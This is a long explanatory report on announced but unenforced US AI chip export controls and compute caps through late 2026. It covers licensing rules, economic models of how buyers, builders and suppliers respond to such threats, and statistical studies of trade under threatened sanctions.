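# How Developers and Suppliers Respond to AI Compute Caps and Chip Export Controls That Are Announced but Not Enforced

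## Threatened, published and enforced limits on AI chips and computing power

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips, and of the machines that make them, to China and a number of other countries. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which can do many multiplications at once, and multiplication is most of the work in training and running AI models. Developers buy GPUs by the thousand or rent time on them, and the processing power they get is called compute. According to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the stated aims of the controls are to keep China from getting the best AI chips or the means of making substitutes, while US firms continue to sell it less advanced goods.

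Firms often learn of a limit on AI chips or computing power well before they have to obey it, through an official's hint, a draft obtained by a newspaper, a bill in committee or a published rule that takes effect four months later. Some of these limits never take effect. An announced but unenforced limit is one that a government has threatened, leaked, proposed or published but that nobody yet has to obey, or that officials do not apply in practice. Companies may still respond to it by buying, shipping or building earlier than planned to beat the expected date (pull-forward), or by dropping business that the law still allows (over-compliance). They may also carry on as before.

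### How export licensing works

An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods or technology abroad without a government licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces American export controls. Whether an AI chip needs a licence depends on how powerful it is, where it is going and who will end up using it.

BIS measures a chip's computing power by total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations the chip can perform per second at its peak, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, which developers widely use for training, performs roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. Multiplying by bit length stops a maker from raising the score just by using shorter, less precise numbers. The strictest category begins at a TPP of 4,800,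 with a lower threshold for chips that have high performance for their area. BIS sets a separate threshold for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI chips need to keep their processors supplied with data. According to CSIS, a country-wide control applies to HBM that moves more than 3.3 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the stack.

Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) says that until November 2026 exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one to supply a company anywhere in the world if its headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. A Chinese company therefore could not lawfully avoid the requirement by buying through a subsidiary in Vietnam. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies that face separate restrictions, and it added 140 names in December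 2024. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology or tools, so US regulation also covers what Samsung and SK Hynix ship from South Korea.

The review policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attaches to a licence requirement determines how restrictive the requirement is. "Presumption of denial" means that an application will almost certainly fail, "case by case" leaves the outcome open, and "presumption of approval" makes approval close to a formality. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved China-bound chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the recent loosening of US policy could shrink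 the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Even a granted licence does not guarantee a sale. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but that none had shipped by then.

CSIS notes that BIS has a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, so exporters do most of the daily work of enforcement by checking their own customers. Their compliance departments therefore have to decide how to treat a customer they can legally sell to today but may be barred from selling to next quarter.

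### Licences, caps and thresholds

Newspapers tend to conflate export controls, which require permission to ship a particular chip to a particular buyer, with country caps, which limit the total a country can import. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration released in January 2025, combined the two. It created a worldwide licence requirement, exempted a group of close allies, continued to bar embargoed countries, and set an allocation for most other countries. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), officials would presume approval of licences up to a country's cap. An approved data-centre company from outside the allied group could install the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced GPUs through 2027, a limit that applied per company and per country. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance)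 a year, about 1,700 chips, were exempt from the licence requirement.

A training compute threshold is an amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which legal duties begin, though developers remain free to exceed it. The Diffusion Rule also contained one. Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) that companies would have needed a licence to export the weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) of a closed model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The rule did not require permission to train such a model, and it did not control models with openly published weights.

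A compute cap limits how much computing power a developer, a training run or a country may use or acquire. A country cap on chip imports is therefore a compute cap, which officials administer through export licences. A cap on training runs would go further by forbidding runs above a set size, which none of the US measures in the table below does. However, according to Morrison Foerster, BIS set the Diffusion Rule's allocations one generation behind what it judged necessary to train the most advanced models with both civilian and military uses.

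### The stages of a limit

The vaguest limits are only rumours. When BIS tightened its chip controls in October 2023, press reports already said that further updates would come at least once a year, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). Chip buyers could learn from these reports to expect more updates, but not what they would be or when they would come.

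In late February 2026 the Commerce Department sent a draft worldwide licensing rule to other agencies for review through the White House office that handles new regulations. *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, a Tom's Hardware article drawing on Reuters, describes the leaked draft's tiers. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would get quick approval, and mid-sized buyers would have to accept American inspectors on site. An organisation that wanted 200,000 or more in one country would need assurances between governments and would have to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States. In March the rule's entry disappeared from the government's tracking system without explanation, and an official told Reuters that the proposal had never got beyond an early draft.

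A pending bill has a public text and sponsors but no date for taking effect. The Remote Access Security Act concerns companies that rent chips in someone else's data centre, often in another country, a practice known as remote access. BIS had long held that selling cloud computing is not an export, since nothing crosses a border. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that BIS could license and penalise remote use as well as shipment, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and the Senate sent it to its Banking Committee the next day. That was the last action listed in February by BillTrack50, a legislative tracker. In early December, The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* still counted the bill among the proposals before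 Congress.

A published rule can take effect before firms have to comply with it, and the time between the two dates is a grace period. The Diffusion Rule was "already in effect" in early 2025, according to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025), but firms did not have to comply with most of its provisions until 15 May. The rule also included limited grandfathering, an exemption for goods bought or built before a rule applies. Chips exported before 15 May were exempt if they arrived by 16 June. Grace periods vary widely. Exporters had about a month in October 2023, four months in January 2025 and a few days in November 2026. BIS can move this fast because it issues most of these measures as interim final rules, which take effect before the agency has dealt with public comments.

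Officials may also leave a rule on the books and decline to apply it. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, a period that lasted eighteen months. The law firm Pillsbury described companies as making "risk-based decisions" about compliance during this time, and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, to rule on the legal status of the press release. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters that they still needed licences to supply firms with headquarters in China, because that requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule.

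A suspended rule differs from an unenforced one because it returns automatically on a known date unless someone acts. The example is the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extends the restrictions on a listed company to any foreign firm at least half owned by listed companies. Their stakes are added together, so holdings of 30 and 20 per cent are enough, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains. BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce in which Beijing suspended its own restrictions on rare-earth exports. On 9 November 2026, it extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) stresses that BIS has neither withdrawn nor rewritten the rule. Its return depends on diplomacy between the US and Chinese governments, which makes the date hard for exporters to plan around.

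The policy behind a rule may survive after the rule is withdrawn. BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in the same document that introduced its new controls on remote access. WilmerHale point out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the new licence requirement starts at less than half the volume that the Diffusion Rule had let through as a small order.

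### The firms concerned

Some AI developers buy the chips they need, and others rent them. Among the buyers are two of the largest Chinese technology companies. Tencent had approvals for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000 in the licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe.

Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, with AMD a smaller rival and Huawei the main Chinese designer. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip, according to one analyst's estimate cited by CSIS. A limit on memory therefore constrains Chinese chip designers even when they have a factory that can make the processor.

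The makers of chip-making tools are one step further up the supply chain. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American, Tokyo Electron is Japanese, and ASML, which makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, is Dutch. Their position differs from Nvidia's because a tool delivered before a control begins keeps producing chips afterwards, as long as someone can maintain it.

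For years, chip controls affected cloud and data-centre operators mainly as buyers, although these operators also sell access to their chips. That changed with the remote-access rule of November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it aimed to stop firms from getting round the controls through data centres in third countries. The rule requires a licence when covered chips go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China, other embargoed countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 750 H100s, a small cluster by current standards. WilmerHale note that the duty falls on whoever holds the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it.

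### Eight measures and the stage each had reached

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Key dates | What it limits | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 controls | Released 7 October 2022 | Advanced chips, supercomputing uses and chip-making tools for China | In force, with later amendments |
| October 2023 update | Announced October 2023; effective 17 November 2023 | More chips and more countries; closes gaps in the 2022 rule | In force, with later amendments |
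| December 2024 controls | Published 2 December 2024 | HBM, more tools, 140 more companies | In force |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Released 13 January 2025; compliance due 15 May 2025 | Chips worldwide, with country caps; weights of the largest closed models | Never enforced; formally rescinded 19 November 2026 |
| Affiliates Rule | Published 30 September 2025; suspended from 10 November 2025 | Exports to firms that listed companies own by half or more | Suspended through 10 January 2027 |
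| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House 12 January 2026 | Would let BIS license remote use of controlled chips | Bill; not passed by the Senate |
| Draft worldwide licensing rule | Sent for review late February 2026; gone from the tracker in March 2026 | Would have tied licences to cluster size and to investment in the US | Withdrawn as a draft |
| Remote-access rule | Released 15 November 2026; effective 19 November 2026 | Chips in data centres that serve Chinese and other restricted firms; all advanced chips to five more countries | In force; 90 days for existing providers |

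The last row covers two situations. New shipments have needed a licence since 19 November, except for goods already in transit, which had 30 days to arrive. Data centres that were already selling significant compute to restricted customers have until about 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or, in the rule's words, "face future export restrictions", as Morrison Foerster report in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is unclear what they would be violating. WilmerHale could not find a prohibition in the rule for such a licence to lift, and they doubt whether BIS has the authority for all of it without the statute that the Senate has not passed.

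Congress may still enact something similar another way. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to add three other chip bills to the annual defence package, which has passed every year for half a century. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would in its revised form permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

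## Theory: how buyers, builders and sellers should respond to a limit that has not yet arrived

Nobody yet knows whether the AI Overwatch Act will become law or whether the Affiliates Rule will come back in January 2027, but chip buyers, data-centre developers and suppliers still have to plan for 2027. Economic theory treats their choices as bets on q, the chance that officials will enforce the limit. Each firm judges q for itself, so two firms that read the same leaked draft may put it at 10 and 60 per cent. The worked examples below use round numbers for easy arithmetic and are not estimates for any real firm.

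### Stockpiling before a cutoff

Take a buyer that installs the same number of AI chips every month and hears that sales to it may stop on a given date. For each chip that it will need m months after that date, it can buy just before the cutoff and store the chip, or it can wait. Storing costs a share c of the chip's price every month. That covers interest, storage and insurance, and above all obsolescence, since the chip loses value as newer ones arrive. Waiting costs nothing if the limit lapses. If officials enforce it, the buyer loses L, again as a share of the price. L might be the premium on a smuggled chip, the extra cost of renting abroad or the profit forgone on a slower domestic chip, whichever is smallest. Buying ahead pays when the expected loss is at least as large as the storage bill:

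q × L ≥ c × m

With q = 0.4, L = 0.5 and c = 0.04, the left side is 20 per cent of the chip's price and each month of storage costs 4 per cent, so the buyer wants five months' stock. Doubling q or halving c doubles the stock. The formula assumes that the rush to buy doesn't raise the price. If the rush adds 10 per cent to the price, only 10 of the 20 per cent is left to pay for storage, and the target falls to two and a half months.

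Suppliers may not be able to deliver that much. If they can ship only 1.5 times the normal volume during a four-month grace period, the buyer gains half a month's supply each month and reaches the cutoff with at most two months' stock instead of five. To reach two months, the buyer must start its extra orders on the first day, and the earliest of them adds a chip to the stock for six months (four before the cutoff and two after). That costs 24 per cent of the chip's price to avoid an expected loss of 20 per cent, so a careful buyer would start about 3.3 months before the cutoff and end up with about 1.7 months' stock. Once q passes 48 per cent, it is worth ordering as much as possible from the first day, and the surge cannot grow any further. Shipment records from a short grace period would therefore look the same whether buyers thought the limit likely or certain.

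Real purchasing departments may follow cruder rules. *When Protection Hurts* (2026), a theoretical paper on supply chains, compares a firm that picks its best defensive response with one that reacts in fixed proportion to the size of the disruption. In that model, only the firm with the proportional rule can overreact. Chip buyers may also order more than they want if they expect suppliers to ration, hoping to get what they need. Orders can then grow far more than deliveries, so they are poor evidence of stockpiling.

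If c and L are known, we can also infer a buyer's q from the stock it holds, using q = c × m / L. In the example, a buyer that holds one month's extra stock is behaving as if q were 8 per cent. Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian (2019), in *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty*, used the same kind of inference on American imports from China in the 1990s, when Congress voted every year on whether to keep tariffs low.

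Stockpiling only moves purchases forward, so theory predicts a dip in purchases after the cutoff, even if officials withdraw the limit, because buyers still have chips to use up. Shipments that jump before a deadline and stay high after a withdrawal would count against pull-forward and suggest growing demand. For equal q and L, buyers should also stockpile more of the goods that hold their value than of those that age quickly. A buyer that does nothing is harder to interpret, because it may have thought q was near zero. Its inaction refutes the theory only if other evidence, such as a survey or the company's own forecast, shows that it took the threat seriously.

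### Building now or waiting

A stockpiler that guesses wrong loses a few months of storage costs, but a firm that builds a data centre its customers then cannot lawfully use may lose most of its investment, so waiting is more attractive to the builder. Suppose a data centre is worth 20 million dollars to its builder if no limit arrives and minus 30 million if one does. The builder can also wait a year until the matter is settled and build only if there is no limit, but the profit is then worth 5 per cent less.

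Building now is worth 20 × (1 − q) − 30 × q, which is 20 − 50q.

Waiting is worth 0.95 × 20 × (1 − q), which is 19 − 19q.

Building now is better than waiting when 20 − 50q exceeds 19 − 19q, which requires q to be below about 3 per cent. At a q of 20 per cent, the project still has an expected profit of 10 million, but waiting is worth 15.2 million. A firm that looked only at whether the project made money on average would build at any q up to 40 per cent. At 3 per cent, the buyer in the stockpiling example would want only about twelve days' worth of extra chips, so a threat too small to show up in shipments can still delay construction.

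Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) gives the general rule. A firm that cannot undo an investment and expects to learn more should invest only if the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting. In the example, a year's delay costs 1 million if no limit comes, and waiting saves 30 million if one does. Setting 1 × (1 − q) equal to 30 × q gives the same 3 per cent. Maoz attributes Bernanke's later "bad news principle" to the combination of irreversibility, uncertainty and the option to delay, and the example depends on all three. A builder that could sell the site at cost would have nothing to fear from a limit. A builder whose grid connection lapses unless it starts now cannot wait, so the 40 per cent figure applies again.

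With grandfathering, a plant finished before the cutoff is worth 20 million whether or not the limit arrives, while waiting is still worth only 19 − 19q million. Building now is therefore better at every q, and its advantage grows as the limit becomes more likely, from 1 million at q = 0 to 8.6 million at q = 0.4. A developer that expects a cap on training runs with an exemption for existing models faces the same calculation and should start its large run early.

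The survey *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1991) shows how rules of this kind depend on the firm's market. The table changes one assumption of the example at a time.

| Case | Highest q at which building now beats waiting |
|---|---|
| No exemption for existing plants | 3% |
| Builder can find other tenants, so a limit costs it 10 million instead of 30 | 9% |
| Rivals move fast, so a year's delay costs 30% of the profit instead of 5% | 17% |
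| Officials promise an exemption and the builder thinks they are as likely as not to honour it | 17% |
| Site or grid connection lapses if the builder waits | 40% |
| Builder is sure of the exemption | Any q |

The case with rival builders is probably the closest to AI data centres, since customers who cannot get compute this year will sign with someone else. This rivalry weakens the theory's usual prediction that uncertainty delays investment. Trust in the exemption also matters, because a builder that thinks officials are at least 60 per cent likely to honour it should build now, whatever value it gives q.

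If an announced limit offers no exemption, construction starts should therefore drop soon after the announcement in the places it covers, and recover if officials withdraw it. If it offers a credible exemption, starts should bunch before the cutoff. The waiting model would be wrong for this industry if starts in capped countries kept pace with starts in exempt ones even though builders put q well above the thresholds in the table. A rise in starts before a cutoff with no exemption would also count against the model if the builders could have waited.

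### Selling: the rush to ship and over-compliance

A supplier is allowed to ship until the compliance date, but it may not want to. Let M be the extra profit from selling goods to a customer that a limit may soon cover rather than to the next buyer in the queue. Let p be the chance that officials later punish the supplier over the sale, and F what the punishment would cost. Shipping pays when M > p × F.

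M depends on how tight the market is. When every chip has several willing buyers, a Chinese order is worth only the premium it carries over the next one, and a small p is enough to make the supplier drop it. When the supplier holds chips designed for one country that it cannot sell elsewhere, M is nearly the whole price, and the supplier will ship as many as it can before sales are cut off.

Sales that seem lawful can still lead to penalties. The customer may turn out to belong to a restricted company, or officials may read an ambiguous rule more strictly than the exporter's lawyers did. An exporter would also have broken an older rule if it had stopped seeking licences for Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries once the Diffusion Rule went unenforced.

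F is easy to underestimate because fines are the smaller part of it. Innes and Sam (2008) recount Harrington's 1988 explanation of why firms mostly comply with environmental law even though fines are low and rare. Regulators concentrate their inspections on firms with bad records, so a firm in good standing complies to avoid that scrutiny. An exporter that needs licences for many customers is in a similar position. Suppose that a lawful but doubtful sale brings M = 10, that p is 10 per cent and that the fine would be 40. The expected fine is 4, so the supplier ships. If a violation would also cost it 100 in delayed licences and extra audits on the rest of its business, the expected cost is 14, so the supplier refuses. This over-compliance is a sensible commercial decision for the supplier.

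Whether suppliers rush sales or hold back depends partly on the terms of the announcement. A published rule with a firm date and clear terms for goods in transit brings p close to zero for anything that ships before the date, so it encourages suppliers to rush shipments. A hint or leaked draft that names a type of customer as a danger gives no date before which sales are safe, so it immediately raises p for every sale to that type of customer. The same draft can make a large company that depends on licences stop selling while a small distributor with one market ships everything it has.

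A supplier's caution also affects how much stock the buyer should hold. If q is 0.4 and there is a separate 25 per cent chance that suppliers will stop selling anyway, the buyer faces a 55 per cent chance of being cut off and should want almost seven months' stock instead of five. It can only build that stock while some supplier is still willing to sell.

Over-compliance theory predicts that lawful sales fall before the compliance date, especially at suppliers with many other licences to protect and for customers whose ownership is hard to establish. The theory would be wrong if those sales held up as well as sales to customers that no draft mentioned. If both fell, that would suggest the market had weakened for other reasons.

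### Credibility and what moves q

So far we have taken q as given. Firms form it by asking what the government will want to do when the date arrives, which may differ from what it announced. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, called a plan consistent if at every date the policy-maker's choice is the best available, given what people have already done. They showed that the best plan is usually not consistent.

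The argument needs only two periods, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), explained when the two economists won the Nobel prize. In the first period firms act on the policy that they expect. In the second, the government chooses the policy, and by then the firms' actions are a fixed fact that it can no longer influence. The best advance plan would have counted one more effect:

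(how much the expected policy changes what firms do beforehand) × (how much that change is worth to society)

A government's best plan takes into account how an expected limit changes what firms do before it arrives. Once that first period is over, the government has no reason to count this effect. Its later choice therefore matches the plan only if the expected limit does not change firms' early decisions, or if those decisions do not affect the government's goals. Otherwise, a government that announces the best plan without being able to bind itself will want to go back on it, and firms know this.

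In Kydland and Prescott's example, society would rather have no houses on a flood plain, so the government announces that it will build no flood defences there. People expect the government to protect any houses anyway, so they build, and the government then builds the defences. Limits on compute can fail in the same way. Suppose that Washington announces a cap on a friendly country's chip imports and that, before the cap takes effect, American cloud companies and the host government invest billions in sites there. Enforcing the cap would then strand an ally's investment and cut American firms' sales, so officials face strong pressure to raise it. Builders who expect this have a low q, and every site they start gives officials another reason to back down.

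The problem can also make a government stricter than it promised to be. Kydland and Prescott suspected that oil companies in the 1970s were holding back from developing new sources because they expected price controls. Supporters of taxing away the companies' excess profits argued correctly that the tax could not affect past decisions, but it could affect later ones. A promise to exempt existing data centres has the same weakness, because restricting a data centre after it is built can no longer discourage anyone from building it. The remote-access rule gave existing providers 90 days, well short of a permanent exemption, so a builder that had counted on being left alone would have trusted grandfathering too much.

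According to Kydland and Prescott, these effects arise even if firms can predict policy only partly, and a change of administration alters expectations at once. Their remedy was rules that are hard to change, and they suggested that Congress might legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. For export controls, such a delay would also give buyers time to stockpile. A limit that everyone believes has q = 1, and the careful buyer in the stockpiling example would start its extra orders about eight months before the cutoff and hold about four months' stock on the day, compared with at most two months' stock under a four-month grace period and none without notice. A government can make a limit credible by announcing it long in advance or prevent stockpiling by announcing it late, but it is difficult to do both. BIS's habit of using interim final rules favours surprise.

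Each time a government withdraws a limit, q falls, but by less than the time before. A buyer might be unsure whether it faces a firm government, which enforces 80 per cent of the limits it announces, or a wavering one, which enforces 10 per cent. If it gives the firm type a 3 in 7 chance, its q is 0.4. By Bayes' rule, one withdrawal lowers the chance of a firm government to 1 in 7 and q to 0.2. A second lowers q to 0.125, and a third to about 0.11. The stock the buyer wants shrinks from 5 months to 2.5, then 1.6, then 1.3. If the government instead enforces a limit after two withdrawals, q rises from 0.125 to 0.26. The builder without an exemption barely changes its plans, because its threshold was 3 per cent and q never falls that low. So a government that keeps withdrawing its limits should see stockpiling fade while some investors still hold back.

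*Rules vs. Discretion*, by economists at the St. Louis Fed, argues that a public that has seen promises broken may stop believing new ones. The threatened tariff rise on Chinese goods fits this pattern. Alessandria and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the probability importers assigned to the rise peaked at 11 per cent in 1994 and became negligible by the end of the decade, during which Congress renewed the low tariffs every year. Their 2024 article puts the average at about 3.2 per cent a year.

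It is less clear that chip firms should learn the same lesson. Tariff renewal came up for the same vote every year, whereas BIS replaced the Diffusion Rule with the remote-access controls. A firm that set its q for the Diffusion Rule close to zero was right about that rule but could still have misjudged the policy behind it. If firms respond as strongly to the fourth threat as to the first, and nothing else about their business has changed, either they do not learn from withdrawals or they are responding to the underlying policy rather than to each rule.

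### Voluntary restraint under threat

A firm that expects a limit can also try to prevent it by doing part of what the limit would require. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled agreements that polluters make with regulators because they face a threat of legislation. Voluntary measures let firms choose the cheapest way to carry them out.

In a simple example, a proposed rule would stop 100 chip shipments and cost the supplier 30 million dollars. Stopping the same 100 voluntarily would cost it 20 million, because it can choose which customers to drop and avoid the paperwork. If q, the probability that the rule takes effect, is 0.4, the supplier's expected cost is 12 million, and for that amount it could give up 60 shipments voluntarily. Officials who wait can expect the rule to stop 40. Any deal between 40 and 60 is therefore better for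 both sides than waiting, and the exact number depends on who bargains better. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Segerson and Miceli (1998) asked whether such agreements are good or bad news for the environment. In this example, the agreement stops more shipments than the uncertain rule would on average, but far fewer than the 100 that a certain rule would stop.

The supplier can also lobby to lower q. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) models both the threat and its chance of becoming law as outcomes of the political process, including lobbying. If lobbying halves q in the example, the supplier's expected cost falls from 12 million to 6 million, and the range for a deal shrinks to between 20 and 30 shipments. Lobbying that costs less than 6 million therefore saves the supplier money, and it also weakens the voluntary restraint.

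The model works less well for an industry of many firms, because when the threat is against all of them, each has an incentive to let the others hold back. This is less of a problem for AI chips than for, say, farm pollution, because Nvidia has a large share of the chip market. For a single dominant supplier, the theory predicts restraint that begins when the threat appears, rises and falls with q, and ends when the threat does. Another explanation, such as reputation or a company's own views on safety, would be needed if a company kept up its full restraint long after the threat had gone, or if companies outside the reach of the law showed as much restraint as those within it.

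### The green paradox and its limits as a model for chips

The best-known theory of perverse responses to announced policy comes from climate economics. *Public policies against global warming* (Sinn, 2008) considers the owner of an oil field, who can pump a barrel today and invest the money, or leave it in the ground and sell it later. Without political risk, the owner is indifferent when the profit per barrel grows at the rate of interest. If there is also a yearly chance that someone will seize the field, the profit has to grow at the sum of the two rates. With interest at 5 per cent and a 10 per cent yearly risk of expropriation, an owner who expects profit to grow by less than 15 per cent a year sells now. A climate policy that will gradually destroy the market has much the same effect as expropriation, so owners who see it coming pump faster, which speeds up the warming the policy was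 meant to slow.

The response to an expected limit depends on how its burden changes over time, not on how heavy the burden is. Sinn (2015), in *The Green Paradox*, defines a "price wedge" as the gap between the price producers would have received without the policy and the price they would receive with it if they kept to their old plans. When the present value of the wedge grows over time, resource owners extract earlier. When it stays constant, they don't change their plans, and when it shrinks, they extract later. He compares a tax that takes a constant share of owners' profits to pressing equally on all the pistons of a connected air system, so that none moves.

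Sinn believes that this has happened. He attributes decades of low oil prices to owners' fear of green policies, and suggests the same fear explains why Germany, with less than 2 per cent of the world's lignite, accounts for 17 per cent of its extraction. Neither observation is strong evidence, since both have other possible causes, and Sinn himself mentions political tension in the Middle East. He also admits that there had been very little empirical research on the paradox by 2015; a later section covers the tests. *A Run on Fossil Fuel?* (2024) reviews theoretical work that varies the degree of competition, how firms produce and invest, and the policy itself. The paradox is weaker if extraction costs rise enough to leave some oil in the ground for good, because a lasting fall in demand then reduces the total owners pump.

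The analogy between oil and chips fails first on supply. Oil already exists, so an owner who sells less today has more to sell tomorrow. Sinn contrasts oil with cars, which producers make to order at a fairly steady unit cost, and chips are closer to cars. A supplier that sells an extra chip before a cutoff does not have one fewer to sell later. It also cannot bring forward next year's production, because factories and memory suppliers limit how much it can ship. Chips that have already left the factory for a market the cutoff would close are the most like oil in the ground, although unlike oil they lose value.

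The harm from hoarding chips also differs from the harm from burning oil early. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, so extra oil burned early keeps adding to the damage. A control on AI chips targets the gap in computing power between countries at a given time, and chips hoarded this year will be outdated in three years. Chip-making tools are an exception because they keep producing chips. Leakage also has a different meaning here. For Sinn, it occurs when one group of countries burns the fuel that another group saves. If Nvidia sells American buyers the chips it may not sell to Chinese ones, the control is working as intended. Harmful leakage would be smuggling the chips or renting them in a third country.

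The rule about the wedge does carry over, and it covers buyers who expect a limit to loosen, whom the stockpiling formula leaves out. They should wait, while buyers who expect it to tighten should buy early. A Chinese company that thinks Washington will license a better chip next year has a reason to put off buying this year's, even if nobody is threatening to cut it off. A surge in purchases just before an expected relaxation would be evidence against this prediction.

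Prices can help show which mechanism is at work. In Sinn's account, sellers rush to sell before the policy takes effect, so volumes rise and prices fall. When buyers stockpile, both rise. If sellers over-comply, lawful sales should fall and the grey-market premium should rise, because buyers turn to the grey market when authorised sellers refuse them. Most AI chips are sold under private contracts, so grey-market quotes may be the only prices outsiders can see.

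## Statistical studies: trade under threatened sanctions and tariffs

In theory, the threat of a limit can either raise trade before the limit arrives, because buyers stockpile, or reduce trade, because sellers over-comply. Economists have found both effects, mostly in goods unrelated to computing, and the differences between their cases help show what to expect for chips.

### Threatened sanctions in yearly trade data

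Most statistical work on sanctions uses a gravity model, which predicts the trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. Researchers then measure how far trade departed from the prediction in years when one country threatened or imposed sanctions on the other. *The impact of economic sanctions on international trade* (Afesorgbor, 2019) applied such a model to the years 1960 to 2009 and found that imposed sanctions lowered trade between the two countries, while threatened sanctions raised it. The same was true of trade in food and medicine. Afesorgbor suggests that firms on both sides stockpile before the sanctions start. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it, because trade data don't record firms' inventories.

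*Winning the War* (Allen 2019), a doctoral thesis at the University of Kentucky, estimates the effects of threatened and imposed sanctions on trade, using data on 180 countries from 1950 to 2005. It uses a separate baseline for each pair of countries and for each country in each year, instead of size and distance, so that a recession or civil war in the target country does not count as an effect of sanctions. It also excludes cases that were themselves trade disputes. When the exporting country made the threat, its sales to the target were 43 per cent higher (a coefficient of 0.359 on the logarithm of exports). Imposed export sanctions had no clear effect. Imposed import bans cut trade by about half, while threats to ban imports had no measurable effect.

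Allen also examined the target's trade with countries outside the dispute, using its ten largest partners from the previous year. During a threat, the target's imports from these countries were about 42 per cent higher, and its exports to them rose by a similar amount. If this is right, a threat gives the target time to find other suppliers before any restrictions are imposed.

These estimates are fragile. Once Allen includes trade with outside partners, the direct effect of an exporter's threat shrinks from 0.359 to 0.235 (about 26 per cent more trade) and is no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. When he splits threats by severity, the effect on outside partners disappears, and five of the six estimates turn negative. The threat of an embargo or blockade also appears to multiply the exporter's sales by five, which is hard to believe.

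One reason may be how Allen handles years with no trade. Zero has no logarithm, so he replaces it with one dollar. A pair of countries whose trade goes from nothing to a million dollars then counts as a rise of 13.8 on the logarithmic scale. If that happened in about 2.6 per cent of the threatened cases, it would produce the whole coefficient of 0.359 even if trade in the other cases did not change.

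Part of the 42 per cent figure for outside partners probably reflects persistence in trade, which would occur with or without a threat. A country enters the target's top ten when trade between the two is already high relative to their own history, and trade that is high one year tends to be high the next.

Timing is the hardest problem for the stockpiling explanation. Allen's data give the start and end of each sanctions case but not the dates of individual threats, and a case lasts 4.2 years on average. A buyer building a stock orders more for a few months and then returns to normal. Trade that stays 43 per cent higher for years needs another explanation, such as governments starting disputes with partners whose trade with them is growing.

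Other work also gives reasons for caution about models of this type. Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues (2026), in *From Imposition to Lifting*, re-estimated the effect of sanctions in force with a method that avoids arbitrary weighting and separates the effects of different measures. They found that sanctions cut trade by 58 per cent, an estimate 50 per cent larger than the traditional method gives. Arbitrary weighting and mixed effects could bias an estimate for threats in either direction. *The Impact of US Trade Sanctions on the Global Trade*, a working paper covering 79 countries from 1980 to 2020, reports that US sanctions also reduced the targets' trade with third countries. *Do China and Russia Undermine US Sanctions?* tested whether sanctioned countries traded more with China and Russia between 1995 and 2019 and found no systematic pattern. Both papers study sanctions in force, so they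 contradict Allen's result for imposed sanctions directly and his result for threats only by analogy.

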